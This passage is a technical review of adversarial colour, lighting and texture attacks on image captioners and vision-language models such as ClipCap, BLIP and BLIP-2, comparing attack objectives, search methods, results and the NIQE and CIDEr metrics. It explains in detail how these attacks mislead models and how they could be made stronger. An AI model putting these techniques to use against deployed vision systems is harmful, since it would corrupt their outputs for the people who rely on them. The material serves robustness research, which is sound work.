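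Automated scores would have been a poor substitute for the human raters. NCF, another recolouring attack, had the best combined result of the six attacks on eight such scores, but the raters judged its pictures the least real.

### From a label to one word

For captioning, Bhattad and colleagues replaced the target label with a target word at a chosen position. At position $w$ the loss is

$$J_w = -\log P(t_w \mid x', S_1, \dots, S_{w-1}),$$

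where $t_w$ is the target word and $S_1, \dots, S_{w-1}$ are the words before it. They took photographs from MSCOCO and tried to change the second word of the caption to "dog" while the rest stayed the same. To invent an example, "a woman holding a tennis racket" would have to become "a dog holding a tennis racket".

They attacked the captioner from *Convolutional Image Captioning* (Aneja, Deshpande and Schwing, 2017). Unlike Show-and-Tell, which carries a running memory from each word to the next, this captioner works directly from the earlier words, using filters that slide along the sentence and cover only what comes before. Its vocabulary has 9,221 words. Image features enter at every position, and the version that uses attention assigns separate weights to the parts of the picture for each word.

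Bhattad and colleagues adapted their attacks to captioning by targeting the second word of the caption, where captioning is most like classification. Most captions start with "a", so the captioner chooses the second word from 9,221 options using the image and a preceding word that hardly varies. This makes it much like a classifier, though one with many near-synonyms among its classes. The new loss is the cross-entropy that attacks on classifiers already use.

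The choice of captioner may have helped as well. Aneja and colleagues found that their captioner spreads its probability over more words than a comparable recurrent one, so "dog" may have less ground to make up. (They measured this without attention.)

For captions, Bhattad and colleagues also changed one setting of cAdv, giving the colourisation network all the colour hints. To encourage the network to copy the colours when it has all of them, Zhang and colleagues had shown it the complete colours in 1% of its training examples. The captioning attack therefore starts from something close to the original photograph, which should help keep the other words unchanged. But it also leaves the network few colours to fill in, and when hints are sparse, the colours look plausible because the network fills them in. I don't know which effect is larger. Either way, people's preferences among the classification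 images are weak evidence about the captioning images.

### Is one word harder than the whole caption?

Bhattad and colleagues consider their task harder than changing the whole caption, because the attack has to change one word and leave the others alone. They are surely right if the whole-caption attack only has to produce a different caption. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried this easier kind of attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning with Latent Variables*, and in both of their examples the captioner produced ungrammatical strings of words.

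The comparison with a targeted attack on the whole caption, such as Show-and-Fool, is less clear. Changing one word and keeping the rest is a special case of such an attack, in which the target is the clean caption with one word replaced. The captioning model already produces all the other words for the clean image.

Xu and colleagues measured something close to this. Their attack can fix the words at some positions and leave the others free. One of their two methods, GEM, alternates between estimating the free words and adjusting the pixels. They ran it on 1,000 photographs with five target captions each, against Show-and-Tell, Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, a captioner trained by reinforcement learning:

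| Captioner | Whole caption fixed | One word fixed, the rest free |
|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | 99.3% | 89.1% |
| SCST | 99.2% | 63.4% |
| Show-and-Tell | 44.0% | 46.1% |

On two of the three captioners, attacks that specified only one word of the caption failed more often than attacks that specified every word, although they needed smaller changes to the pixels. Xu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the unspecified words, which can come out in many ways and alter the words that follow. Bhattad and colleagues' task leaves no words unspecified, because the rest of the caption must stay the same. They thought this requirement made the task harder, but it may make the search easier.

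The swap might also be hard because the captioner may never write a sentence like "a dog holding a tennis racket". Xu and colleagues used targets that the captioner had already written for other photographs. When they tried in a small test to force captions with attributive clauses ("a man who is..."), they failed on all three captioners. "A dog sitting on a bench" should be much easier to get, and the difficulty of a swap probably depends a lot on the photograph.

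The position of the target word also matters, at least for some captioners. Xu and colleagues found that attacks on Show-and-Tell succeeded steadily less often from the earlier words to the later ones, which they attributed to the model receiving the image only at the start. The second word is about the earliest worth changing. The convolutional captioner receives the image at every word, so its later words may be easier to change than Show-and-Tell's, but "dog" as the second word still looks like a favourable test.

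### Examples without a success rate

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* shows altered photographs with their new captions in the main text and more in the appendix, where the target words are "dog" and "bird". For captioning, it reports no success rate, caption score or human rating of the pictures.

Examples are enough to show that an attack is possible. The cAdv examples prove that some photographs can be recoloured so that the captioner writes the wrong noun, that gradients can find such a recolouring, and that the attacker doesn't need to change the lightness. The tAdv examples prove a little less because the texture comes from a picture of the target class, which makes the mistake more understandable when, for example, a captioner writes "dog" for a photograph with dog fur worked into it.

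Successful examples don't establish how often the colour and texture attacks work, and the measured rates for other attacks vary widely. One method got its single target word into the caption 89.1% of the time on one captioner and 46.1% on another. Settings can matter as much as the captioner. When Xu and colleagues reran Show-and-Fool against Show-and-Tell with a fixed balance between loss and distortion, its margin loss produced the exact target caption 65.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues, who adjusted the balance for each photograph, had reported 95.8%.

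The examples are also a poor guide to how much the attacks would lower caption scores, which later studies of colour attacks such as ColorFool rely on. Bhattad and colleagues count one wrong noun in an otherwise unchanged caption as a complete success, but it would barely lower a score such as BLEU-1.

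## Six colour and lighting attacks given one caption objective

Yang and colleagues wanted baselines for LightD, the relighting attack they introduced in May 2025, so they ran six published colour and lighting attacks on captioners under a single objective. These runs produced caption scores, whereas Bhattad and colleagues had only shown examples of captions that changed. The six attacks otherwise have little in common. One adjusts two numbers per photograph, another adjusts about a quarter of a million, and two search at random, without gradients. The same new loss can therefore help some attacks much more than others.

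### The objective

For a photograph $x$ with a reference text $w$, the attacker looks for an altered picture $x'$ that maximises

$$J(x') = \mathrm{CE}(x', w) + \cos\big(h(x'),\, h(x)\big).$$

The first term is the victim's loss between the altered picture and the reference text. The second term is meant to keep the picture natural. In it, $h$ is the CLIP ViT-B/32 image encoder, and the cosine is 1 when the features of the altered and original pictures point in the same direction.

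Yang and colleagues write the first term with an image encoder and a text encoder, and give cross-entropy as an example of the loss. For a captioner, this most likely means the word-by-word cross-entropy from the background section, which *ClipCap* (2021) also uses to train the captioner of that name. The study attacks this captioner, BLIP and BLIP-2.

Yang and colleagues call the maximisation of $J$ a new termination condition, replacing the rule that an attack stops once the label changes. But this doesn't define when to stop, because the attacker never knows whether a picture with a higher $J$ exists. In practice, the attacker has to run a fixed number of steps or trials and keep either the last picture or the best one.

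Some of the signs in Yang and colleagues' definitions need correcting. Near the start of the paper, they also ask for the picture that maximises $J$, but there they define $J$ as the similarity between the picture and the text. Taken literally, that attack would make the picture match its caption better. They evidently meant to push picture and text apart, because their later definition uses the loss, and they explain beside it that the features should be "as different as possible" from those of the text. They call the second term a "cosine similarity loss", a name programmers often use for one minus the cosine. Maximising that would drive the altered picture away from the original, but their explanation shows that they meant to keep the two pictures' features close.

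### How strongly the objective protects the picture

The formula gives neither term a weight. The cosine starts at 1 for the unaltered picture and can only fall, while the cross-entropy has no upper limit. In the invented example of the sleeping cat, the change from "sleeping" to "lying" came with a rise of 0.30 in the loss, summed over the caption's six words. That rise would offset a drop in the cosine from 1 to 0.70. If the program averages the loss over the words, as many do, the same change raises the loss by only 0.05, which offsets a drop to 0.95. How strongly the cosine term restrains the attack therefore depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged, which Yang and colleagues don't specify.

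The cosine is also an imperfect measure of naturalness. CLIP's features should mostly reflect what a picture shows, so a purple lawn may barely change them even if a person finds it unnatural. An attack that controls individual pixels can even fill the picture with noise while keeping the features nearly unchanged. Zhao, Pang and colleagues had already shown that small pixel changes can alter CLIP's features almost however the attacker chooses.

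The two terms may even work against each other when ClipCap is the victim. ClipCap feeds a photograph to a CLIP encoder, and a small mapping network turns the resulting features into a prefix, a series of vectors that the language model GPT-2 processes as if they were words before generating a caption. GPT-2 receives information about the photograph only through the CLIP features. If those features come from ViT-B/32, the cross-entropy rewards moving the same vector that the cosine rewards keeping still. The caption can't change unless the vector does, so the attack would have to find a direction in which a small turn of the vector changes the caption a lot.

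ClipCap comes in two versions, one with an MLP as its mapping network and one with a transformer, and they appear to use different encoders. *From Image Captioning to Visual Storytelling* (2025) used both and reports a vision transformer with 512 output features for the MLP version and a ResNet with 640 for the transformer version. ViT-B/32 outputs 512 features, so the MLP version probably shares its encoder with the naturalness term, although the 2025 paper labels that encoder "huge", which ViT-B/32 isn't. Yang and colleagues don't name the version they attacked. Their appendix mentions a "lightweight transformer-based architecture", which suggests the transformer version, but GPT-2 is a transformer too, so the phrase could fit either.

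If the versions do match, the two networks probably have the same weights. *Communication breakdown* (2022), which used the transformer version, notes that its CLIP encoder is frozen, so training on captions did not change it. In Show-and-Tell, by contrast, fine-tuning had altered the encoder. BLIP and BLIP-2 do not use ViT-B/32 as their encoder, so the conflict can only arise with ClipCap.

### Shifting hues and recolouring regions

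Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, started from the finding that people name objects by their shape more than by their colour. Their attack, SemanticAdv, describes each pixel by its hue (a position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue components). It then shifts the hue of all pixels by one number and their saturation by another:

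$$x'_H = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x'_S = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1).$$

SemanticAdv draws a hue shift and a saturation shift at random up to 1,000 times and stops at the first picture that the classifier labels wrongly. The hue shift can take any value from the start, but the saturation shift begins at zero and its range widens with every trial, so the first pictures tried have nearly the original colourfulness. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the attack lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. More than 14% of the pictures fooled the classifier at the first attempt.

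The attack shifts every pixel by the same amount, so it adds no noise, but it can turn faces green. Keeping the value fixed also doesn't preserve perceived brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same value, yet on a standard screen yellow has about thirteen times the luminance of blue.

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) was a response to such pictures. It works in Lab, a colour space that separates lightness (L) from a green-to-red scale (a) and a blue-to-yellow scale (b), and it leaves lightness unchanged. A segmentation network first divides the photograph into regions, and ColorFool restricts the four kinds that would look wrong in unusual colours. People keep their colours, plants may move only to colours between green and yellow, and sky and water may move only to colours between green and blue. A red sunset would therefore turn blue or green. Everything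 else, such as walls, curtains or cars, can take any colour.

Within these limits the shifts are random. ColorFool multiplies them by $n/N$ in trial $n$ of $N$, which keeps the early pictures close to the original, and it stops when the label changes. Each region that may change has two settings, its shifts in a and b. The formula in *ColorFool* can be read as giving all the unrestricted regions one shared pair, but *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) writes it with a separate pair for each region. Either way, a typical photograph has perhaps ten or twenty settings at most. The result also depends on the segmentation, and Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *ALA* that a sea may end up in two colours if the network splits it into two regions.

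### Bending a colour curve or a lightness curve

Photo editors let users bend a curve that assigns a new brightness to every old one. AdvCF, short for Adversarial Color Filter, does this with gradients. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, build the curve from $K = 64$ straight pieces, and the slope of piece $k$ is

$$\frac{K\,\theta_k}{\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_K}.$$

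Red, green and blue each have their own curve, which makes 192 settings. The attack adjusts these settings over 100 gradient steps to lower the Carlini and Wagner loss, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels.

After each step, AdvCF clips every $\theta_k$ to between $1/K$ and $16/K$, so every piece slopes upwards and none is more than 16 times as steep as another. Black and white stay unchanged, and a pixel with more red than another never ends up with less. Pixels that share a colour still share one afterwards, wherever they are in the picture. ACE, AdvCF's predecessor, instead penalised each setting's distance from its starting value.

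Before Yang and colleagues adapted AdvCF to captioning, Zhao, Liu and Larson had tested it not only on image classifiers but also on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, and on a network that rates how attractive photographs are.

ALA, the Adversarial Lightness Attack, bends a similar curve for the lightness channel of Lab and leaves the colours unchanged. It has only 64 settings. With a curve that always rises, it fooled the classifier ResNet-50 on 84.3% of photographs. Huang and colleagues then let pieces of the curve slope downwards, so that a light area can become darker than a dark one, and started the search from random settings instead of those that reproduce the original picture. The success rate rose to 99.0%, but many pictures looked wrong.

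They therefore added two restraints. The new lightness values must stay within the original's range, which prevents overexposed and underexposed areas. A penalty also discourages flat pieces, which would give several shades the same lightness. The final version fooled ResNet-50 97.5% of the time.

With that penalty, ALA minimises the classifier's lead minus a multiple of the average $|\theta_k|$. The caption objective is maximised, so the multiple must be added instead. When Huang and colleagues write ALA as a maximisation, they mistakenly subtract the average, which would reward the flat pieces they want to avoid.

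Yang and colleagues class ALA as a relighting attack, but its single curve treats all pixels of the same lightness alike, so unlike a lamp, it can't brighten the left side of an evenly lit wall and darken the right.

### Attacks on detail, exposure and single pixels

*EdgeFool* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2019) also changes only lightness, but by amounts that vary across the image. It trains a small convolutional network afresh for each photograph to produce a smoothed version of it. The attack treats the difference between the photograph and the smoothed version as detail, amplifies it and adds it back. With the paper's settings, faint details come out almost four times as strong.

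The attack changes what the network leaves out of the smoothed version, and therefore what counts as detail, but not the amount of sharpening. A smoothing loss, with ten times the weight of the adversarial loss, keeps the network's output close to that of an ordinary smoothing filter. Training continues until the label is wrong and the smoothing loss is below a threshold. Judging by the layer sizes in the paper, the network has about 32,000 weights, all of which the attack can adjust. Because the sharpening is built in, an EdgeFool picture looks processed even before the attack makes any change to mislead a model.

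Jadena isn't strictly an attack on classifiers. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Spot the Chameleon?*, made it to defeat co-salient object detection, in which a program receives several photographs and marks the object they have in common. Jadena alters one photograph so that the program no longer finds the object there. It multiplies the picture by an exposure map and adds noise:

$$x' = \theta_e\, x + \theta_n.$$

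The logarithm of the exposure is a degree-ten polynomial in pixel position, with 66 coefficients. A map of small offsets, two for each pixel, lets the exposure vary locally. One penalty keeps the exposure close to normal and another keeps the offsets smooth. The noise can differ at every pixel, up to 16 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. For a 224 by 224 picture, the coefficients, offsets and noise values total about 251,000 settings, more than the picture has colour values.

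The noise in Jadena is a complete norm-bounded attack by itself, and it contributes more than the change in exposure. One detector, GICD, missed the object in 23.5% of unaltered photographs. Changing the exposure alone raised that share to 32.3%, adding noise alone raised it to 52.6%, and doing both raised it to 68.9%.

Jadena, whose loss is also unusual, takes 20 gradient steps to make a ResNet-50's features as uniform as possible across the picture, so that no object stands out. It doesn't query the detector or need a label.

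| Attack | What it changes | Settings per picture | Search | How it keeps the picture natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | hue and saturation everywhere | 2 | random | one shift for all pixels, small saturation shifts first |
| ColorFool | colours of regions | 2 per region | random | limits for people, plants, sky and water, small shifts first |
| ALA | one lightness curve | 64 | gradient | original colours and lightness range, penalty on flat pieces |
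| AdvCF | three colour curves | 192 | gradient | rising curves of limited steepness |
| EdgeFool | fine detail in lightness | about 32,000 | gradient | original colours, smoothing loss |
| Jadena | exposure and pixel noise | about 251,000 | gradient | smooth exposure, noise limit |

Yang and colleagues say in their abstract that such attacks struggle on vision-language models because the attacks have "restricted optimization spaces". This is plausible for SemanticAdv, ColorFool, ALA and perhaps AdvCF, but it can't explain Jadena, which has more settings than an ordinary pixel attack. Elsewhere in the paper they blame the lack of constraints on colour and lighting, but five of the six attacks have quite specific constraints, and even SemanticAdv tries small saturation shifts first.

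### What a new loss can do for each search

A gradient attack with settings $z$ follows the direction

$$\nabla_z J = \Big(\frac{\partial x'}{\partial z}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} J.$$

The last factor describes how the objective responds to a change in each pixel. Replacing a label loss with a caption loss changes this factor, and therefore the direction of every step. It does not change the other factor, which describes how the settings affect the pixels.

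In ALA, this second factor reduces the gradients at some 50,000 pixels to 64 numbers. Suppose darkening a dog and lightening the path behind it would each harm the caption. If the dog and path have the same lightness, the curve must change both in the same way, so the two effects partly cancel. This limits AdvCF a little less because two areas of the same lightness often differ in colour. EdgeFool can adjust detail separately in different places, and Jadena can adjust single pixels, so these attacks can make the fullest use of a caption gradient.

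SemanticAdv and ColorFool draw their images at random, so a new loss changes only which image they keep. If a fraction $p$ of the draws would ruin the caption, at least one of $N$ draws does so with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which is 86% when $p$ is 0.2% and $N$ is 1,000. The value of $p$ depends on the transformation and the captioner, not on the loss.

Gradients would find little that random search misses in SemanticAdv, because a thousand draws cover its two settings about as well as a 32 by 32 grid. In ColorFool, a photograph with four changeable regions has eight settings, and a thousand draws cover them only as well as a grid with fewer than three values per setting. ColorFool therefore probably misses many harmful recolourings. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) cites this reliance on random trials as a difference from its own attack, which also uses gradients from a substitute model.

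Zhao, Liu and Larson compared AdvCF's gradient search with a random search over the same settings. The random search was much weaker, even with ten times as many trials as AdvCF takes steps. Dividing the curves into more pieces helped the gradient version and made the random one worse. The reason is that random draws cover a large space too thinly, which applies to captions as well as to the classifier they tested.

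The new loss also requires more access to the victim. SemanticAdv and ColorFool originally needed only the label it returned. They now need the probability it gives to each word of a reference text to compute that text's cross-entropy, and a captioning service may not reveal those probabilities. An attacker who sees only captions could rank the pictures by a caption score instead.

### What the old stopping rule did for the pictures

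SemanticAdv and ColorFool start with small shifts and stop at the first success, so they tend to return a mild alteration, which is a large part of how they keep pictures natural. If an attack instead runs all its trials and keeps the picture with the highest objective, the order of the trials no longer matters. The last trials, which allow the largest shifts, are then the most likely to produce the chosen picture, and only the cosine term favours milder ones. This change should therefore make the two random attacks stronger but their pictures less natural.

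The gradient attacks lose less, because the limits on AdvCF's curves and ALA's range of lightness apply however long the search runs. EdgeFool is less clear, because its stopping rule depended on both the wrong label and a threshold on the smoothing loss. If an adapted version drops both, the network's output is not guaranteed to resemble a smoothed picture, although the smoothing loss may still keep it close to one.

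Jadena has no rule about labels that a caption objective could replace. It takes 20 steps regardless of what any model predicts for the image. To give it the caption objective, Yang and colleagues would have had to replace the loss that makes features uniform with the caption objective, or add the objective to that loss, and compute gradients through the captioner. That would turn a black-box attack into a white-box one.

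### Settings the study leaves out

The paper and its appendix list the datasets, the three captioners and the number of photographs (1,000 from each test set), but not the step counts, step sizes or numbers of trials for the six adapted attacks. They also don't specify whether each attack kept its own restraints, such as ALA's penalty or EdgeFool's smoothing loss, once the cosine term was added to preserve the image.

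The number of trials matters most for the random attacks. In the earlier example, cutting the trials from 1,000 to 100 would lower the chance of finding a harmful picture from 86% to 18%. A weak result for ColorFool could therefore be due to too few trials as easily as to a robust captioner.

Yang and colleagues also do not say which text served as the reference. Each photograph in their captioning datasets has about five human captions. If an attack makes only one of these improbable, the captioner may still produce something close to another, and the caption scores would hardly fall. Using all five, or the captioner's own description of the clean photograph, would give the attack a different target.

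Jadena's results suggest that Yang and colleagues may have run it with its original loss, on ResNet-50 features, in which case its scores aren't evidence about the caption objective. On MSCOCO, Jadena's images left ClipCap with 53% of its original CIDEr. In the experiments of Mei and colleagues, pixel changes of at most 4 steps, a quarter of Jadena's noise limit, left LLaVA with 6%. The two attacks targeted different models, and the cosine term may have weakened Jadena, particularly if ClipCap used the same encoder. But gradients through the captioner, with noise of up to 16 steps at every pixel, should have done far more damage.

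## How far the six attacks damaged captions and image quality

All six adapted attacks lowered CIDEr, the caption score that gives most weight to informative words, on every captioner and dataset that Yang and colleagues tried, by between 8% and 82%. Some attacks hardly changed NIQE, the study's only measure of image quality, while others doubled it, which should mean a much worse picture. Yang and colleagues concluded that existing attacks "fail to achieve adversarial attack performance and visual naturalness simultaneously". By their own scores, SemanticAdv achieves both, but it changes only colour, which NIQE ignores.

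They attacked ClipCap, BLIP and BLIP-2 with 1,000 photographs from each of three captioned collections, MSCOCO, Flickr8K and Flickr30K, and used the five standard scores to compare the new captions with the human captions of the originals. (They don't specify the version of BLEU, but values around 0.75 for unaltered photographs point to BLEU-1.)

### The results on MSCOCO

The table gives CIDEr, with the loss relative to unaltered photographs in brackets, and NIQE.

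| Attack | ClipCap: CIDEr | NIQE | BLIP: CIDEr | NIQE | BLIP-2: CIDEr | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.094 | 9.53 | 1.355 | 5.79 | 1.330 | 9.52 |
| ALA | 0.839 (−23%) | 9.81 | 1.251 (−8%) | 5.79 | 1.178 (−11%) | 9.65 |
| ColorFool | 0.590 (−46%) | 9.68 | 0.961 (−29%) | 5.83 | 0.979 (−26%) | 9.71 |
| Jadena | 0.582 (−47%) | 20.39 | 1.021 (−25%) | 9.91 | 0.927 (−30%) | 19.82 |
| SemanticAdv | 0.463 (−58%) | 9.48 | 0.840 (−38%) | 5.67 | 0.835 (−37%) | 9.31 |
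| AdvCF | 0.390 (−64%) | 9.79 | 0.886 (−35%) | 5.82 | 0.850 (−36%) | 9.89 |
| EdgeFool | 0.200 (−82%) | 20.00 | 0.619 (−54%) | 8.31 | 0.899 (−32%) | 11.97 |

ALA, which adjusts a single lightness curve, preserves image quality but does little damage to the captions. On BLIP, its images have the same NIQE as the clean photographs to two decimal places, and BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and SPICE each fall by 5% or less.

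EdgeFool, which exaggerates fine detail, has the opposite effect on ClipCap. The METEOR score falls to 0.124, close to the 0.11 that Chen and colleagues found between captions with little in common, so most of the captions probably no longer describe the photograph. The attack also more than doubles NIQE.

The three colour attacks, SemanticAdv, ColorFool and AdvCF, lie between these extremes. They reduce CIDEr by 46% to 64% on ClipCap and by 26% to 38% on BLIP and BLIP-2, and the NIQE of their images is at most 4% above that of the clean photographs.

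Attacks that reduce image quality more don't always damage captions more. On ClipCap, Jadena, which changes exposure and adds pixel noise, damages captions about as much as ColorFool does (47% against 46%), but its NIQE is twice as high, which indicates worse image quality. AdvCF and ALA have good and almost identical NIQE scores on ClipCap, but AdvCF is a fairly strong attack that does nearly three times as much damage as ALA.

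What an attack's settings control also seems to matter more than how many there are. SemanticAdv has only two settings, but it did more damage than Jadena on all three captioners and all three datasets, which is evidence against the attacks being weak because they have too few settings. Two settings that can change every hue in a picture to any other hue can take it further from the captioner's training data than 64 settings that only redistribute lightness.

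### The order changes with the captioner

The losses on the Flickr collections are similar, although the captioners start from lower scores there.

| CIDEr | ClipCap, Flickr8K | ClipCap, Flickr30K | BLIP, Flickr8K | BLIP, Flickr30K | BLIP-2, Flickr8K | BLIP-2, Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.545 | 0.433 | 0.844 | 0.674 | 0.924 | 0.745 |
| ALA | −31% | −30% | −11% | −9% | −17% | −17% |
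| ColorFool | −53% | −46% | −41% | −37% | −33% | −32% |
| Jadena | −50% | −47% | −33% | −35% | −34% | −34% |
| SemanticAdv | −64% | −60% | −47% | −47% | −40% | −42% |
| AdvCF | −69% | −66% | −47% | −42% | −41% | −41% |
| EdgeFool | −74% | −78% | −63% | −65% | −22% | −15% |

EdgeFool is the strongest attack on ClipCap and BLIP on every dataset. On BLIP-2, however, it ranks third on MSCOCO, fifth on Flickr8K and last on Flickr30K, behind even ALA. The other five attacks keep roughly the same order across models and datasets.

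BLIP-2 may be less sensitive to exaggerated detail, but the NIQE values suggest another explanation. EdgeFool produced much milder pictures in the BLIP-2 run, where they score 12.0, than in the ClipCap run, where they score 20.0. In both runs, clean MSCOCO photographs score about 9.5 and Jadena's pictures score about 20. Fewer training steps or weaker gradients through BLIP-2 could have left EdgeFool's network close to its initial state. Testing BLIP-2 on the pictures that EdgeFool made for ClipCap would separate the two explanations, but Yang and colleagues report no such test.

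The same reversal appears when the models answer questions about MSCOCO photographs instead of captioning them. EdgeFool lowered BLIP's accuracy from 86.5% to 58.5%, more than any of the other five attacks, but it lowered BLIP-2's accuracy only from 56.8% to 51.1%, the same drop that ALA caused.

### How NIQE scores a picture

The statistics that NIQE compares with those of undistorted photographs all come from brightness. From the brightness $I$ of each pixel it subtracts the average brightness $\mu$ of the surrounding pixels, then divides by their contrast $\sigma$ (the local standard deviation) plus one:

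$$\hat I = \frac{I - \mu}{\sigma + 1}.$$

*A Feature-Enriched Completely Blind Image Quality Evaluator* (Zhang, Zhang and Bovik, 2015) explains that these normalised values follow a bell curve in an undistorted photograph. Blur, noise and compression change the shape of the curve. NIQE cuts the picture into blocks and computes 36 numbers for each one. Two of these give the shape and width of the distribution of normalised values. Another 16 describe the products of neighbouring values in four directions, which capture how brightness changes from one pixel to the next. The other 18 are the same measurements at a second scale.

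The blocks of a picture have a mean $\nu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ over these 36 numbers. NIQE compares them with the mean $\nu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ of a reference set:

$$D = \sqrt{(\nu - \nu_0)^\top \left(\frac{\Sigma + \Sigma_0}{2}\right)^{-1} (\nu - \nu_0)}.$$

In *NIQE Software Release* (Mittal, Soundararajan and Bovik, 2012), the standard reference set comes from 125 undistorted photographs, and the standard block is 96 by 96 pixels. The calculation uses no human ratings. *RIQE* (2026), which adapts NIQE to medical scans, notes that NIQE builds its reference only from the sharper blocks of the reference photographs but uses every block of the picture it scores. A clean photograph with a lot of blank sky or blurred background may therefore score worse.

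### What NIQE misses

NIQE's formula uses only brightness. BasicSR, an image-restoration toolkit with a widely used version of NIQE, converts the picture to brightness by default, and MMEval's *NaturalImageQualityEvaluator* offers two kinds of greyscale. Yang and colleagues don't name the version they used, but these all apply the same brightness formula. ColorFool leaves lightness alone, so it could turn a wall orange and hardly change the NIQE score.

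SemanticAdv does alter brightness when it shifts hues, but the normalisation removes most of that effect. Suppose an attack changes the brightness in some small area from $I$ to $aI + b$. The average becomes $a\mu + b$ and the contrast becomes $a\sigma$, so the normalised value is

$$\frac{(aI + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma + 1} = \frac{a(I - \mu)}{a\sigma + 1}.$$

The shift $b$ cancels, and the factor $a$ nearly cancels as long as the local contrast is well above one step on the 0 to 255 scale. A smooth curve is almost straight over a small range of brightness, so the same argument applies to most of what ALA and AdvCF do. These attacks could make a picture far too dark, or give it a strong colour cast, without worsening NIQE much.

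EdgeFool and Jadena change the properties that NIQE measures. EdgeFool amplifies faint detail more than strong edges, so the normalised pixel values no longer follow their usual distribution. Jadena can add different noise to two neighbouring pixels, which disturbs the products of neighbouring pixel values.

EdgeFool's NIQE score may overstate the damage to its pictures. *Barriers towards no-reference metrics application to compressed video quality analysis* (2019) compared several quality scores with the choices of 473 viewers, who judged compressed versions of five videos. NIQE had the lowest correlation with the viewers' choices, 0.85, while PSNR, a simple measure of pixel differences from the original, reached 0.98. NIQE did worst on a clip of a playground, where it gave bad scores to the detailed texture of grass and sand. An attack that strengthens texture could get a bad score for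 the same reason, even if a person would only find the picture a bit sharp. A score of 20 still probably means visible damage, but it doesn't show that EdgeFool's pictures look less natural than SemanticAdv's.

NIQE's designers knew of these gaps, and one of the three, Bovik, helped develop an extended version in 2015. It adds statistics of colour, gradients and texture at several scales, and scores each block of the image separately before averaging. This version would have assessed the three colour attacks more fairly, though colour statistics still can't establish whether a particular object, such as a face, is the right colour.

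### Clean photographs with different scores

The clean MSCOCO photographs have NIQE scores of 9.53 in the ClipCap runs, 5.79 in the BLIP runs and 9.52 in the BLIP-2 runs. NIQE does not depend on the captioner, so the scored images must have differed between runs, most likely because Yang and colleagues resized them to each captioner's input size before scoring them.

Picture size strongly affects NIQE. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP encoders, contains only four full blocks, and one of 384 by 384, a common size for BLIP, contains 16. NIQE estimates the mean of 36 numbers from those few blocks. Even if the blocks came from the same distribution as the reference set, the mean of $n$ blocks would typically lie about $\sqrt{36/n}$ from the reference mean by chance, which is 3 for four blocks and 1.5 for 16. Blocks from one photograph also resemble each other, which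 makes the error larger. A clean score of 9.5 may therefore mostly reflect a small picture. For comparison, MathWorks' *niqe* page gives 2.55 for an undistorted sample photograph of a lighthouse, and BasicSR's documentation gives 5.73 for one of a baboon.

NIQE values from different captioners are therefore not comparable. EdgeFool's pictures for BLIP score 8.31, better than the untouched photographs in the ClipCap runs, but this doesn't mean that they look better. Even percentage rises are risky to compare, because picture size contributes a different amount to the scores. The clean scores for ClipCap and BLIP-2 also differ by about 0.2 on Flickr30K, which could come from another small difference in resizing or from a separate random draw of photographs for each captioner.

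### Does any attack achieve both aims?

SemanticAdv fits the study's conclusion poorly. It lowers CIDEr by 37% for BLIP-2 on MSCOCO, more than any of the other five attacks. Across all nine combinations of captioner and dataset, it lowers CIDEr by 37% to 64%, while its NIQE is 0.5% to 2.2% below that of the clean photographs. ColorFool and AdvCF fall short of this result only because their NIQE is sometimes a few percent above the clean value.

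Yang and colleagues set no threshold for a successful attack and describe the six attacks as having "a certain degree of attack capability", so it's hard to know whether they would count 37% as a success.

A better reply is that SemanticAdv's pictures look wrong. Yang and colleagues point to unnatural colours in their sample images, and Shamsabadi and colleagues made the same complaint about SemanticAdv when they introduced ColorFool as a rival. Applying the same hue shift to a whole photograph often gives skin and grass unnatural colours. This reply probably saves the conclusion for SemanticAdv, but it requires setting aside the study's only measure of naturalness. It is also less convincing for ColorFool, which lowered the captions' CIDEr scores by 26% to 53% despite its limits on colour. Human judges would be needed to settle whether those pictures look natural.

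### What a fall in CIDEr says about a caption

CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) compares every sequence of one to four words in the generated caption with the sequences in the human captions. Each sequence has a weight that grows with the logarithm of its rarity, so "a" counts for almost nothing compared with "surfboard". For each sequence length, CIDEr computes the cosine similarity between the weighted counts of the generated caption and those of each human caption, then averages over the human captions. The final score is the mean over the four lengths.

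A cosine of such counts can't exceed 1, so a score of 1.094 must come from a variant, CIDEr-D. This variant multiplies the score by ten, limits the credit for repeated words and lowers the score of captions that are longer or shorter than the human ones. Ordinary good captions thus get little more than a tenth of the maximum, because people describe the same picture in many ways. CIDEr also doesn't measure the share of captions that are correct, so a loss of 37% does not mean that 37% of the captions are wrong.

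Changing one word can lower a caption's score considerably, even when the new caption is accurate. Suppose the human caption is "a red bus parked on a street" and the captioner writes the same sentence for the clean photograph. A colour attack turns the bus blue, and the captioner writes "a blue bus parked on a street", which is true of the altered picture. Without the rarity weights, the cosines for sequences of one, two, three and four words fall from 1 to 0.89, 0.67, 0.60 and 0.50. Their mean is 0.66, a loss of 34%. If the captioner had instead written "a red truck parked on a street", the mean would be 0.55, a loss of 45%. The wrong vehicle reduces the score more than the correct colour does, mostly because "truck" comes later in the sentence, where more sequences contain it.

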